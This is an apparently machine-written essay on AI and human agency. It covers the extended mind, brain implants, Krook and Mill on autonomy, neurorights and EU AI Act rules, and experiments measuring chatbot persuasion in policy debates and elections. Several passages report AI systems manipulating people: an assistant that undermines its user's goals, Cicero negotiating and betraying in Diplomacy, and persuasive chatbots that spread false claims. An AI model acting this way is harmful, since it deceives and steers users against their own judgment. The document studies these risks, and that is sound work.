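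A tool could mislead its user even if no intruder has tampered with it. Clowes and colleagues describe someone who decides to give up takeaway food, but whose AI assistant has learned their old habits and keeps showing them special offers, and even has a pizza delivered. Such an assistant would make it harder for its user to change. Commercial products can also be easy to use while hiding their makers' goals. But the same kind of technology can help people change on purpose, as when someone uses a fitness tracker to keep to an exercise target they have set. Clowes and colleagues point out that planning and self-control are central to human agency, so a tool that supports them could become part of that agency.

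Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo, whom Clowes and colleagues quote, argue that a manufacturer should not update a tool that extends the user's mind without informed consent, because on a strict reading of the extended mind this would be like modifying the user's brain. Clowes and colleagues respond with the example of an app that supplies facts about women's basketball. If a bug made it give wrong answers, users would expect the company to fix it, even though the fix would change their beliefs. Users could perhaps agree in advance to factual corrections but not to changes in the tool's goals. That would be hard to enforce for a chatbot, because a single round of training can change both its factual answers and its goals.

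People can trust an AI system with some tasks and not others, just as they rely on their own memory for faces but check it for dates. They could let the system do their arithmetic without letting it choose whom they vote for. They could also check its work many times before trusting it automatically. The remaining danger is that a company can replace the system overnight, and a user's years of experience with the old one may be a poor guide to the new one.

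### Speaking and walking again

Direct links to the brain have most clearly increased the agency of people who had lost the ability to speak or move. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that withholding these devices is not a neutral choice, because many such patients describe their condition as a kind of imprisonment.

*An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a 45-year-old man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. On the first day of use, after 30 minutes of calibration, the system got 99.6% of words right from a vocabulary of 50. On the second day, it got 90.2% right from a vocabulary of 125,000. With further training it reached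 97.5%, and it kept that accuracy for the rest of the study, which continued for more than eight months after surgery. He used the system to converse for over 248 hours at about 32 words a minute, roughly half the speed of the 62-word-a-minute system described earlier but with about a tenth of the errors.

Movement is harder to restore because the signal has to get past the injury and into the legs. In 2016 researchers in Switzerland used a link of this kind to help a paralyzed monkey walk, and in 2023 they reported that one had helped Gert-Jan Oskam, who had injured his spinal cord in a cycling accident about ten years before. Two implants, each with 64 electrodes, record from the area of his brain that controls leg movement. Software estimates which movement he intends, and 16 electrodes stimulate his spinal cord below the injury. The system let him stand, walk, climb stairs and cross rough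 ground. After 40 training sessions he could also walk with crutches when it was off. Oskam had previously used a spinal stimulator without the brain implants, and he said that the stimulation had controlled him then but that he now controlled it.

Each of these results comes from one carefully chosen volunteer with a team of specialists. We can infer little from them about what an implant would do for a healthy person, who can already speak about 150 words a minute. But the results do show that AI can contribute a good deal to an action that is still plainly the person's own, at least when the person knows what they want to say and can see whether the output is correct.

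Other patients are less sure which actions are their own. The *Nature* article that warned about manipulation through brain interfaces described a man who had used a stimulator for depression for seven years. He had begun to wonder whether some of his behavior toward other people came from the device, the depression or himself, and said the distinction had blurred until he was not sure who he was. The electrodes acted on his mood, so he had no clear intention to compare his behavior with. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the same problem for devices that detect a person's emotional state and adjust the stimulation in response.

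People can also react to the same device in opposite ways. In an Australian trial, an implant monitored the brain activity of patients with epilepsy and warned them when a seizure was likely. One patient felt that the warnings left her with no control, and became depressed. Another felt that she and the device had become one, and she grieved when doctors removed it after the manufacturer ran out of money. Her case is probably the closest real one to Otto losing his notebook. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argued in 2023 that removing such a device might violate a patient's human rights. Both patients' accounts come from interviews, and nobody knows how common either reaction is.

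Speech implants may also pick up more than a patient wants to say. In a 2025 Stanford study, four people with paralysis silently imagined sentences, and a system decoded them with up to 74% accuracy. In another task, it also detected some of the numbers they counted in their heads, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers. This weakens the earlier assurance that decoding speech movements doesn't expose private thoughts. The researchers therefore tested a lock that opened only when the user thought of the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which the system recognized more than 98% of the time. Such a lock lets the patient decide whether to speak, provided that nobody else can change the software.

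### Keeping up with AI

Musk wants brain interfaces to do more than treat patients. At a Neuralink event in 2019 he said that humans would be left behind even if AI turned out to be benign, but that a fast enough interface would let them "go along for the ride". Altman wrote in the 2017 post quoted earlier that a merge was probably the best outcome people could hope for. The argument runs roughly as follows:

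1. AI will become far more capable than any unaided human.
2. People who can exchange information with it only by talking and typing will be too slow to matter.
3. A high-bandwidth link to the brain would remove that limit.
4. So people should merge with AI if they want to have a say in the future.

The third premise depends on the connection being the slow part. Zheng and Meister, who estimated the throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second, think the brain itself is the slow part. They predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same rate as everyone else. An exocortex that did some of the thinking might avoid this limit, but then the extra speed would come from the machine.

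A faster link to an AI would still not put the human in charge. Something similar has happened in chess. For some years after Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams in 1998, a good player working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves on them.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit based on the usual spread of results, which lets different tasks be compared. Adding AI tended to help when the human was better alone, but adding the human tended to make things worse when the AI was better alone. These experiments did not link people's brains to the AI. A better link might reduce misunderstandings, but it would not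 give the human anything to add.

Clark has held that the human organism is the core and most active part of extended thinking. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes and challenges this view, arguing that the Internet makes it newly possible for a machine's thinking to extend into people. Schneider's global brain would be an example, since Schneider describes its human members as nodes.

One way to tell which part is central is to ask which one starts the process. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by drawing on a database of 58 of his publications. They concluded that the database was not part of the chatbot's mind in the way that the notebook is part of Otto's. Otto decides to open his notebook, but a separate program searched the database and passed the results to the language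 model, so the model could just as well have been an extension of that program.

Their case concerns software, but the test is also useful for people. A lawyer who asks an AI system to find precedents is extending her own thinking. If the system runs the case and sends a question to her implant whenever it needs a human opinion, her role is closer to that of a database. Her link might be equally fast in both arrangements, but she is decisive in the first because she sets the goal and can reject the answer. She needs no implant to do either.

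Merging might still help if it let people understand what a very capable system was doing, because being able to reject an answer is of little use to someone who can't judge it. But the interface would have to improve human judgment, and moving more data won't necessarily do that. The argument also appeals to a fear of being left behind, and that fear would put pressure on people who would rather not have an implant.

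### Groups that decide better

People could also become more capable by linking up with one another. Lyreskog and colleagues mention pneumonia diagnosis as one task that swarm software has improved. In a 2019 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues asked small groups of radiologists to judge 50 chest X-rays together over a network. Each radiologist pulled a shared marker toward the answer they favored and could change their pull as they watched it move, while the software used their behavior to estimate how strongly they held their view. The groups diagnosed pneumonia more accurately than the radiologists did individually, and combining the groups with a deep-learning system worked better than using either alone. The test was small, though, and Rosenberg founded the company that sells the software.

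Doctors can get some of this benefit without linking up in real time. Zöller and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses that doctors and five language models had made separately for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, mainly because the doctors and the models made different mistakes. This suggests members of a group should form their own opinions before they combine them. If every doctor asked the same chatbot first, their mistakes would probably become more alike. The study's models are well behind today's best, and better ones might leave the doctors less to correct.

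A more accurate group doesn't necessarily give its members more agency. The patient gains from a better diagnosis, but a radiologist whose view rarely moves the marker may have less influence than when working alone. Members who share a goal, as these radiologists did, may not mind this loss of influence. The loss would matter much more in a group deciding what its goals should be.

*An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) argues that AI could improve groups by understanding their members. There is some evidence that theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, helps human groups. In a 2010 study of 699 people, Anita Woolley and colleagues found that groups did better across a range of tasks if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The correlation was modest, at 0.26,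 but the members' average intelligence predicted group performance less well.

Harré and colleagues hypothesize that AI with a theory of mind would help in the same way. They support this with simple mathematical models, in which a group is collectively intelligent to the extent that it processes more information together than its members would separately. This measures how much the members' interactions contribute, but it doesn't show whether the outcome is good for them, so traders who panic because other traders are panicking might score quite well.

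Their best example of an AI system that models other minds also shows the risk. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, estimated what the other players intended and negotiated with them in writing. It finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and its opponents did not realize it was an AI. Diplomacy rewards people for winning allies and sometimes for betraying them. An AI system with an accurate model of what each team member wanted could clear up a misunderstanding between two colleagues, or turn them against each other for someone else's benefit.

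### Keeping the user in charge

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a design that would give people this kind of help without taking over their decisions. It is for extended reality, meaning headsets and glasses that add to or replace what people see. These devices need no surgery, but they can change the evidence a person acts on. For example, a prototype called Ad-Blocked Reality hid billboards. Its users reported feeling calmer and more focused, but a device that hides billboards could also hide a warning sign.

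Self++ has three main requirements, which Piumsomboon presents as defenses against three kinds of manipulation. Transparency means the system shows what it is doing, why, and its level of confidence, which makes it harder to trick people. Adaptivity means the system gives less help as users get better at a task, which strengthens their own reasoning and makes the system less likely to bypass it. Negotiability means users can refuse or reverse what the system does, which makes it harder to pressure them.

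Piumsomboon describes nine roles a system could play and gives an example of each. As a tutor, it would guide a trainee electrician with arrows and ghostly images of hands over a real electrical panel. As an "agentic worker", it would draft routes for aircraft, but an air traffic manager would handle any conflicts and could reverse each clearance before it went out. A person whose glasses removed clutter from a scene could ask the system to show what it had removed.

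These are sensible precautions, but some of them depend on users noticing that they need them. Someone who doesn't suspect anything important is missing has no reason to ask what the glasses removed. People may also prefer less control. Piumsomboon cites a study of construction work in which a system that gave workers less control reduced their workload but made them feel less autonomous. A tired worker might gladly accept that trade every day. And a company that earns money when people depend on its product has little reason to gradually withdraw its help.

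Self++ is a plan for building and evaluating such systems, not evidence that people would use the controls. It also gives up some of the automatic trust that made Otto's notebook seem like part of his mind. To a person who regularly questioned and overruled it, the system would be a good adviser rather than an extension of their mind, but that person would be much harder to mislead.

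## The case for keeping human agency

Self++ would let people overrule a system, but someone whose adviser is nearly always right has little reason to. Defenders of human agency have to explain why people should choose their own careers even if an AI system or a well-run collective would usually choose better ones for them.

People who argue for keeping human agency give three main reasons. Running one's own life may be good in itself, even if somebody else would run it better. People who still judge for themselves may catch a system's mistakes. And consent, elections and blame may make sense only among people who make their own decisions.

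### The happy slave

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts entirely in their interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because the results are better. Institutions then come to prefer its decisions and resist human ones. Krook thinks this would be a disaster even if everyone were comfortable, because no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy.

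Krook's test case is the happy slave. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh defended American slavery by claiming that slaves in the South were the happiest people in the world. Even if one slave really was content and his owner gave him excellent advice, most people would still think something was badly wrong with his life. This suggests that contentment and good outcomes are not all that matters.

Krook weakens the example by denying that the slave could be happy, quoting Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. This is a good answer to Fitzhugh, who was describing real people. But the example can show that autonomy matters for its own sake only if the slave is truly content. If he is secretly miserable, his misery is enough to explain what is wrong.

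A contented slave differs from someone who relies on AI because his owner could sell him tomorrow. Krook cites the view that a person is free when no one has arbitrary power over them. On that view, the slave is unfree even if his owner never gives an order, while someone who follows an assistant's advice every day is free as long as they can stop. The contented slave is therefore better evidence against giving anyone unchecked power than against taking good advice.

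Krook also compares life under AI to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to manage the affairs of someone it considers unable to do so. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, though she was well enough to tour for much of that time. "I just want my life back," she told the judge. Krook treats her experience as a preview of how people would feel if AI made every decision in their best interests. But Spears disputed that her guardians were acting in her interests, and alleged that they had made her keep a contraceptive device against her will. Her case better illustrates how hard it can be to regain the right to decide, since a person whom a court has found incompetent must persuade the court otherwise.

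A cleaner test case would be a woman whose assistant chose her city, job and husband. She could have refused each time but never thought to, and everything turned out well. Some people will feel that her life lacks something, and others will think she was lucky. Krook's best reason for siding with the first group comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. An assistant that satisfied all of the woman's wants might leave her with no occasion to ask which of them she was glad to have. That would be a real loss, although a different assistant could prompt her to ask.

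The best objection to this argument is that some choices are better delegated. Krook reports a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If driving ourselves leads to more deaths, it is hard to argue that nothing could compensate for giving it up. Krook replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. But a car that refuses a trip is very different from one that only does the driving, because passengers in the second car still choose the destination, which is the decision that mattered to them.

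The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* similarly notes that some critics say brain enhancement would devalue achievement by making it too easy, but that few people think anyone should swap their car for a horse because riding is harder. The entry adds that AI might take over so much thinking that people become generally passive, which would be worse than losing any one skill.

If a self-directed life is good in itself, the choices most worth keeping are those that shape a life, such as what work to do, whom to live with and what to believe. People should also keep the power to take back anything they delegate. They have little reason to insist on choosing their own route to the airport. Dating is somewhere in between. Bumble's chief executive has explored letting users' chatbots date each other to find good matches. Matchmakers have long done much the same, and the couple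 can still reject the match after meeting, so users would give up less control than it might seem.

Krook's claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is too strong. People who join armies and religious orders give up much of their autonomy for something they value more. Nyholm, who thinks values should support one another, might reply that comfort is worth less to someone who had no part in choosing it. Autonomy would then be very important, but other things could still outweigh it.

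### Mill and the correction of errors

Krook assumes an adviser that is never wrong about what is good for people. Real advisers make mistakes, and the classic argument for independent judgment starts from that fact. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion is assuming that they cannot be wrong. The opinion might be true, or might contain part of the truth that everyone else has missed. Even if the opinion is false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own view and come to hold that view as a prejudice. Mill thought people could correct their mistakes, but only through experience and discussion.

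He applied the same reasoning to ways of life. Nobody knows in advance which kinds of life will suit which people, so he wanted people to try different ones and let others see the results. If everyone in a society follows the same plan, they learn nothing about the alternatives, even if the plan is good.

Mill also believed that individuality is good in itself. He asked readers to suppose that machines in human form could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them. In a passage that Krook quotes, Mill compares human nature to "a tree, which requires to grow and develop itself on all sides". Like the argument about the happy slave, this one depends on a view about what makes a life good. The argument about errors does not, so it can also persuade people who care only about results.

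Suppose nearly everyone asks the same AI system about their medicines, and it is wrong about one rare combination of drugs. A patient who asks two doctors may discover the error. But if both doctors only repeat what the system told them, their agreement will look like confirmation. To catch the error, someone has to know enough to suspect the system and be willing to say so.

However, people already defer to doctors and other experts, and medicine still corrects its mistakes. A patient with leukemia has no useful opinion about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. Clinical trials, pathologists and regulators catch the errors, and patients who overrule their doctors because of something they read usually do themselves harm. So catching errors seems to require a few skilled people rather than everyone thinking for themselves.

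This is a strong objection, but ordinary people still have judgments to make. A patient knows whether the pain has stopped, and whether another three months of life would be worth spending in hospital. An expert who understands the drug can still misjudge both. Deferring to doctors is also safer than it looks, because licensing boards, courts and rival doctors check their work. Someone who defers to a chatbot may be relying on checks that do not exist yet.

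The few skilled people also have to be trained. Krook compares skills to muscles, which weaken without use. Krook also cites a study of wages and employment in more than 160 countries that found demand for skilled production workers had declined since the 1950s. As those jobs disappeared, people lost the chance to learn the crafts. Society can usually do without a lost craft if machines make the product well, because anyone can spot a defect such as a hole in a shirt. But a hospital that stopped training people to read scans, because software did it better, would eventually have nobody who could tell when the software was wrong.

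Mill's argument therefore supports preserving some skill and dissent across society. Enough people have to understand each important field without AI, they have to differ in outlook, and they need the power to stop a system they think is failing. Everyone else can defer to AI most of the time. How much skill and dissent is necessary depends on the system. If AI systems became much better than people at finding one another's mistakes, human checking would add less and the argument would weaken. It would still mostly hold for mistakes about what people want, because people have evidence about their own wants that no system can get without asking them.

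### Consent, votes and responsibility

In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, a lecture published in the McGill Law Journal, Minow (2026) compares AI with autocracy. Autocrats exaggerate threats, flood people with propaganda and attack universities and the press until many people give in. Minow argues that companies design chatbots to flatter users and sound confident so that people keep coming back. She thinks autocrats and chatbots both make people passive and deferential. Passivity weakens the independence people need to resist an autocrat or change how companies build AI.

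The comparison is uneven. Minow's example of passivity under AI is Spotify, whose listeners accept whatever it plays next. They may be missing good music, but they can turn it off without risking arrest. She also accepts that companies don't have to design the technology this way. Her more important point is that both can take away agency gradually, "without obvious or dramatic moments of consent or coercion", so people may never get the chance to refuse.

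Human agency matters because several institutions depend on people making decisions. Minow leaves most of that premise unstated, but Krook writes that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely. An election gives a government authority because the voters chose it. If an assistant that knew its users' interests filled in ten million ballots accordingly, each ballot might be the one that served its owner best, but the result would show what the assistant had calculated. The company that ran the assistant could then change the government by updating the software.

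Consent and responsibility also depend on human agency. A signature on a hospital form permits an operation only if the patient has decided to have it. The law excuses people who had no control over what they did, for instance because they were unconscious. If a bank employee refuses a loan because software rejected the application, and neither understands the decision nor could have changed it, the applicant has nobody to argue with and it is hard to say whom to blame.

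Nobody makes up their mind alone. Children learn to reason from parents and teachers, and voters rely on parties, newspapers and friends. Philosophers who call autonomy "relational" argue that such dependence is part of what makes people able to govern themselves. A union member who votes as the union recommends has still voted freely, and a patient who asks her daughter what to do has still consented. If those kinds of dependence are acceptable, depending on an AI system cannot be wrong merely because it is dependence.

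Help should leave the person able to decide. A union member knows which side the union is on, can hear the other side from a neighbor, and can vote against the union's leaders. A chatbot's bias may be harder to detect, and it may influence millions of people in the same direction. But a chatbot that explained a confusing ballot measure fairly could leave a voter better able to decide than a party's leaflet would. Minow agrees that AI could help citizens deliberate, for example by summarizing many more public comments than officials could read, and calls projects in Taiwan, California and Canada promising.

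Under this argument, people need only a modest amount of agency, but everyone needs it. Voters have to understand roughly what they are choosing and be able to refuse, but they don't have to be experts or choose well. A skilled minority can catch a system's errors for everyone else but cannot consent for them. Resistance may also need only a minority. Minow cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent protests were about twice as likely to succeed as armed conflicts, and that movements involving 3.5% of a population had almost never failed. A country could therefore have enough independent people to overthrow a dictator even if millions of its voters had stopped deciding anything.

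### Cognitive liberty

Many of the legal proposals start from cognitive liberty, which is roughly the freedom to control one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as another name for freedom of thought and lists privacy and autonomy as its main elements. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed making cognitive liberty a human right, along with mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The right to mental integrity would protect people from harmful interference with their minds, and the right to psychological continuity would protect them from unwanted changes to their identity. Advocates call such rights "neurorights".

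Cognitive liberty protects people who refuse a brain implant and, on most accounts, people who want one. The volunteers in Danaher and Petersen's hivemind could therefore appeal to it too. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider writes that the mind's future should be both "a cultural decision and an individual decision", and that AI companies should not settle it. The two decisions can conflict, since a society might reject merging while some of its members want it.

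Critics of neurorights say existing human rights already cover the mind. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has included freedom of thought since 1948. They also worry that special laws for the brain would draw attention away from companies that collect data on what people do every day. For now the critics have a point about priorities, because people can still spoil an attempt to read their thoughts from a brain scan, but they tell chatbots what they are thinking.

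### Protection for brain data

Chile was the first country to put neurorights in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and directs lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information from it. Chileans rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023, so the amended one stayed in force.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, soon tested it. He bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, made by the American company Emotiv. He found that he could not access his own recordings without paying for a license, while the company kept them on its servers. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered the company to delete his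 data. The court held that using such data for research required his specific consent, even if the data were anonymous, and told the authorities to review the device.

The amendment covers both implants and headsets. Its reference to mental integrity might conceivably help someone manipulated by a chatbot, but it gives special protection to brain activity. The Emotiv case was about who could keep a record of that activity, so the court did not have to decide what counts as interfering with a person's beliefs.

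Some American states have also protected brain data through privacy law. Colorado and California did so in 2024. California's definition of neural data leaves out anything a company infers from non-neural information, so it would cover someone's mood if a company worked it out from an implant, but not from their typing.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. According to a guide that UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions published in January 2026, the text covers implants, wearable devices and data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance. It does not cover an ordinary chatbot that only reads what people type, but a chatbot in glasses that tracked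 the wearer's eyes to judge their mood would be much closer to its subject.

Several provisions address dangers that Rafferty and others describe. Governments should make sure that nobody uses neurotechnology to enforce conformity, for instance in political opinions. Employers may introduce it only if workers actively opt in and can opt out at any time, and schools should have oversight to detect dependency and loss of skills. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* adds that governments should ban the use of neural data to manipulate people through recommendations, restrict its use for "nudging", and ban marketing to people while they sleep. They should also prohibit direct or indirect pressure to accept enhancement, which would help people who fear falling behind without an implant.

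None of this is legally binding, and a government that wanted to control its citizens' thoughts could ignore it. It may still influence later laws. Inside Privacy notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, which is binding, comes closest to a law against induced beliefs. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to distort people's behavior, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

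The ban applies to chatbots and to implants that use AI. According to the Act's preamble, machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier. The ban would not cover an implant that ran on a fixed program without AI.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, left it in place. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), added bans on practices involving child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented. These new bans have applied since December 2. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the same limit applies to manipulation. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones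 2026* (2026) reported no known formal enforcement action under any of the original bans as of April 2026.

Even a determined regulator would struggle to enforce the ban. Suppose a chatbot flatters a man for a year and he slowly adopts the political views it expresses. The ban concerns decisions rather than beliefs, so a regulator would have to show that the chatbot caused a particular decision and that significant harm was likely to follow. Voting for a different party is a decision, but few courts would want to call it a harm. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where a government would be most tempted to use such techniques.

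The Act's transparency rules are less dramatic but may help more people. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says they have applied since August 2, 2026. They include a duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This doesn't show people whether the advice is biased, but it at least gives them a reason to ask.

Krook's contented, well-advised citizen would get almost no protection from these laws, since the assistant neither deceives nor harms anyone. A law that forced people to make their own decisions would itself conflict with cognitive liberty. Minow's milder proposal would require companies to offer an easy way to opt out of AI tools, including AI-filtered news, and to disclose what part AI played in a service or decision. People could still delegate as much as they liked, but stopping would be easier.

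## How far AI can change beliefs when it tries

Researchers can measure a chatbot's influence more easily than a regulator enforcing the European ban could, because they can choose at random who talks to it. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together two years of research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, including dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The institute says its studies show that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. The changes are large compared with those produced by political campaigning, but most seem to fade.

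### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell people whether theirs was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

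The human persuaders had financial incentives to try hard. In every group except the randomly chosen members of the public, the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the closer they came to matching the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

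| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Knew the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
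| AI | 6 models | Instructions to supply information | 13 to 14 |

The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, well short of the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Professional Go players improved after a program beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could improve too. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

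The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. These are small sums, and people may be more careful with a bank transfer than with a bonus they have just received.

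AI had a similar effect on petition signing. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes another experiment from the institute's review, with 14,779 British adults. About 21% would ordinarily sign a real petition on the issue discussed, but about 40% signed after a ten-minute conversation with an AI. Signing takes little effort, but it is the kind of public act that campaigns spend money to get.

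In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if participants had only been telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear, it would be hard to explain an effect that lasted for months. This argument is reasonable for the part of the shift that lasted, but it doesn't show how sincere the rest was.

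### More information, faster

The AI had an obvious advantage over the debaters in speed and length. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The software also stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text, which a campaign worker could do, so the contest may have somewhat understated how fast humans can reply.

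To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write only about 51 words. The models followed the length instruction loosely, so the researchers adjusted it daily to bring the overall average back to the target. Under these limits, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, to exactly the same level as the coached debaters'.

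Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 claims specific enough to check at full speed, and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans almost disappeared.

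The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. The coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12 claims per conversation, even though they made only four or five, judging by how much they improved. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of hearing fewer claims.

An earlier study in *Science*, by researchers from the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, also found that information mattered most. Models that gave more facts persuaded more people, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background added little. The study covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to the institute. Simon reports that a conversation moved people's views by about 10 points on average and was 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message.

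Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots that gave the most information also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, who worked on the study, told the magazine, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". An AI pressed to produce dozens of facts may run out of accurate ones.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people were poor at noticing their partner's false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

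### Voters in three countries

Many people have never thought hard about a given policy, but most voters in a presidential election already favor a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change their minds. During campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

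Lin and colleagues then asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. They compared people who had talked to an AI supporting one candidate with people who had talked to an AI supporting the other.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in share choosing the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
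| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures are larger than the effect of a single AI, because they compare two groups that AI had pushed in opposite directions. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points during conversations with the pro-Harris AI, and support for Carney rose by 5.0 points during conversations with the pro-Carney AI. The effects were smallest in the United States, perhaps because few Americans were still undecided about Trump. A two-point shift could still decide a close election if it happened across the whole electorate and lasted until people voted.

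The American conversations also affected whether people planned to vote. Hearing an AI argue for their own candidate made supporters about two points more likely to say they would vote, compared with hearing an AI argue for the opponent. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind.

Lin and colleagues report that the effects on candidate preference were larger than the effects researchers usually find for video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which fits the slow decline Hackenburg and colleagues measured over a longer period.

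The election experiments give more mixed evidence about how much facts matter. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some of the AI models to argue without facts or evidence. Support for Poilievre then rose by 2.5 points during the conversation, instead of 7.2. But they found no significant drop in the effect on votes for Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. People can evidently change their vote for reasons other than facts, or may recall some facts themselves when an AI raises an issue.

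The AI models' accuracy also varied with the candidate they argued for. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, warn that AI may end up "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If so, a campaign could benefit from inaccurate claims even if nobody told the AI to make them.

### Why older averages are lower

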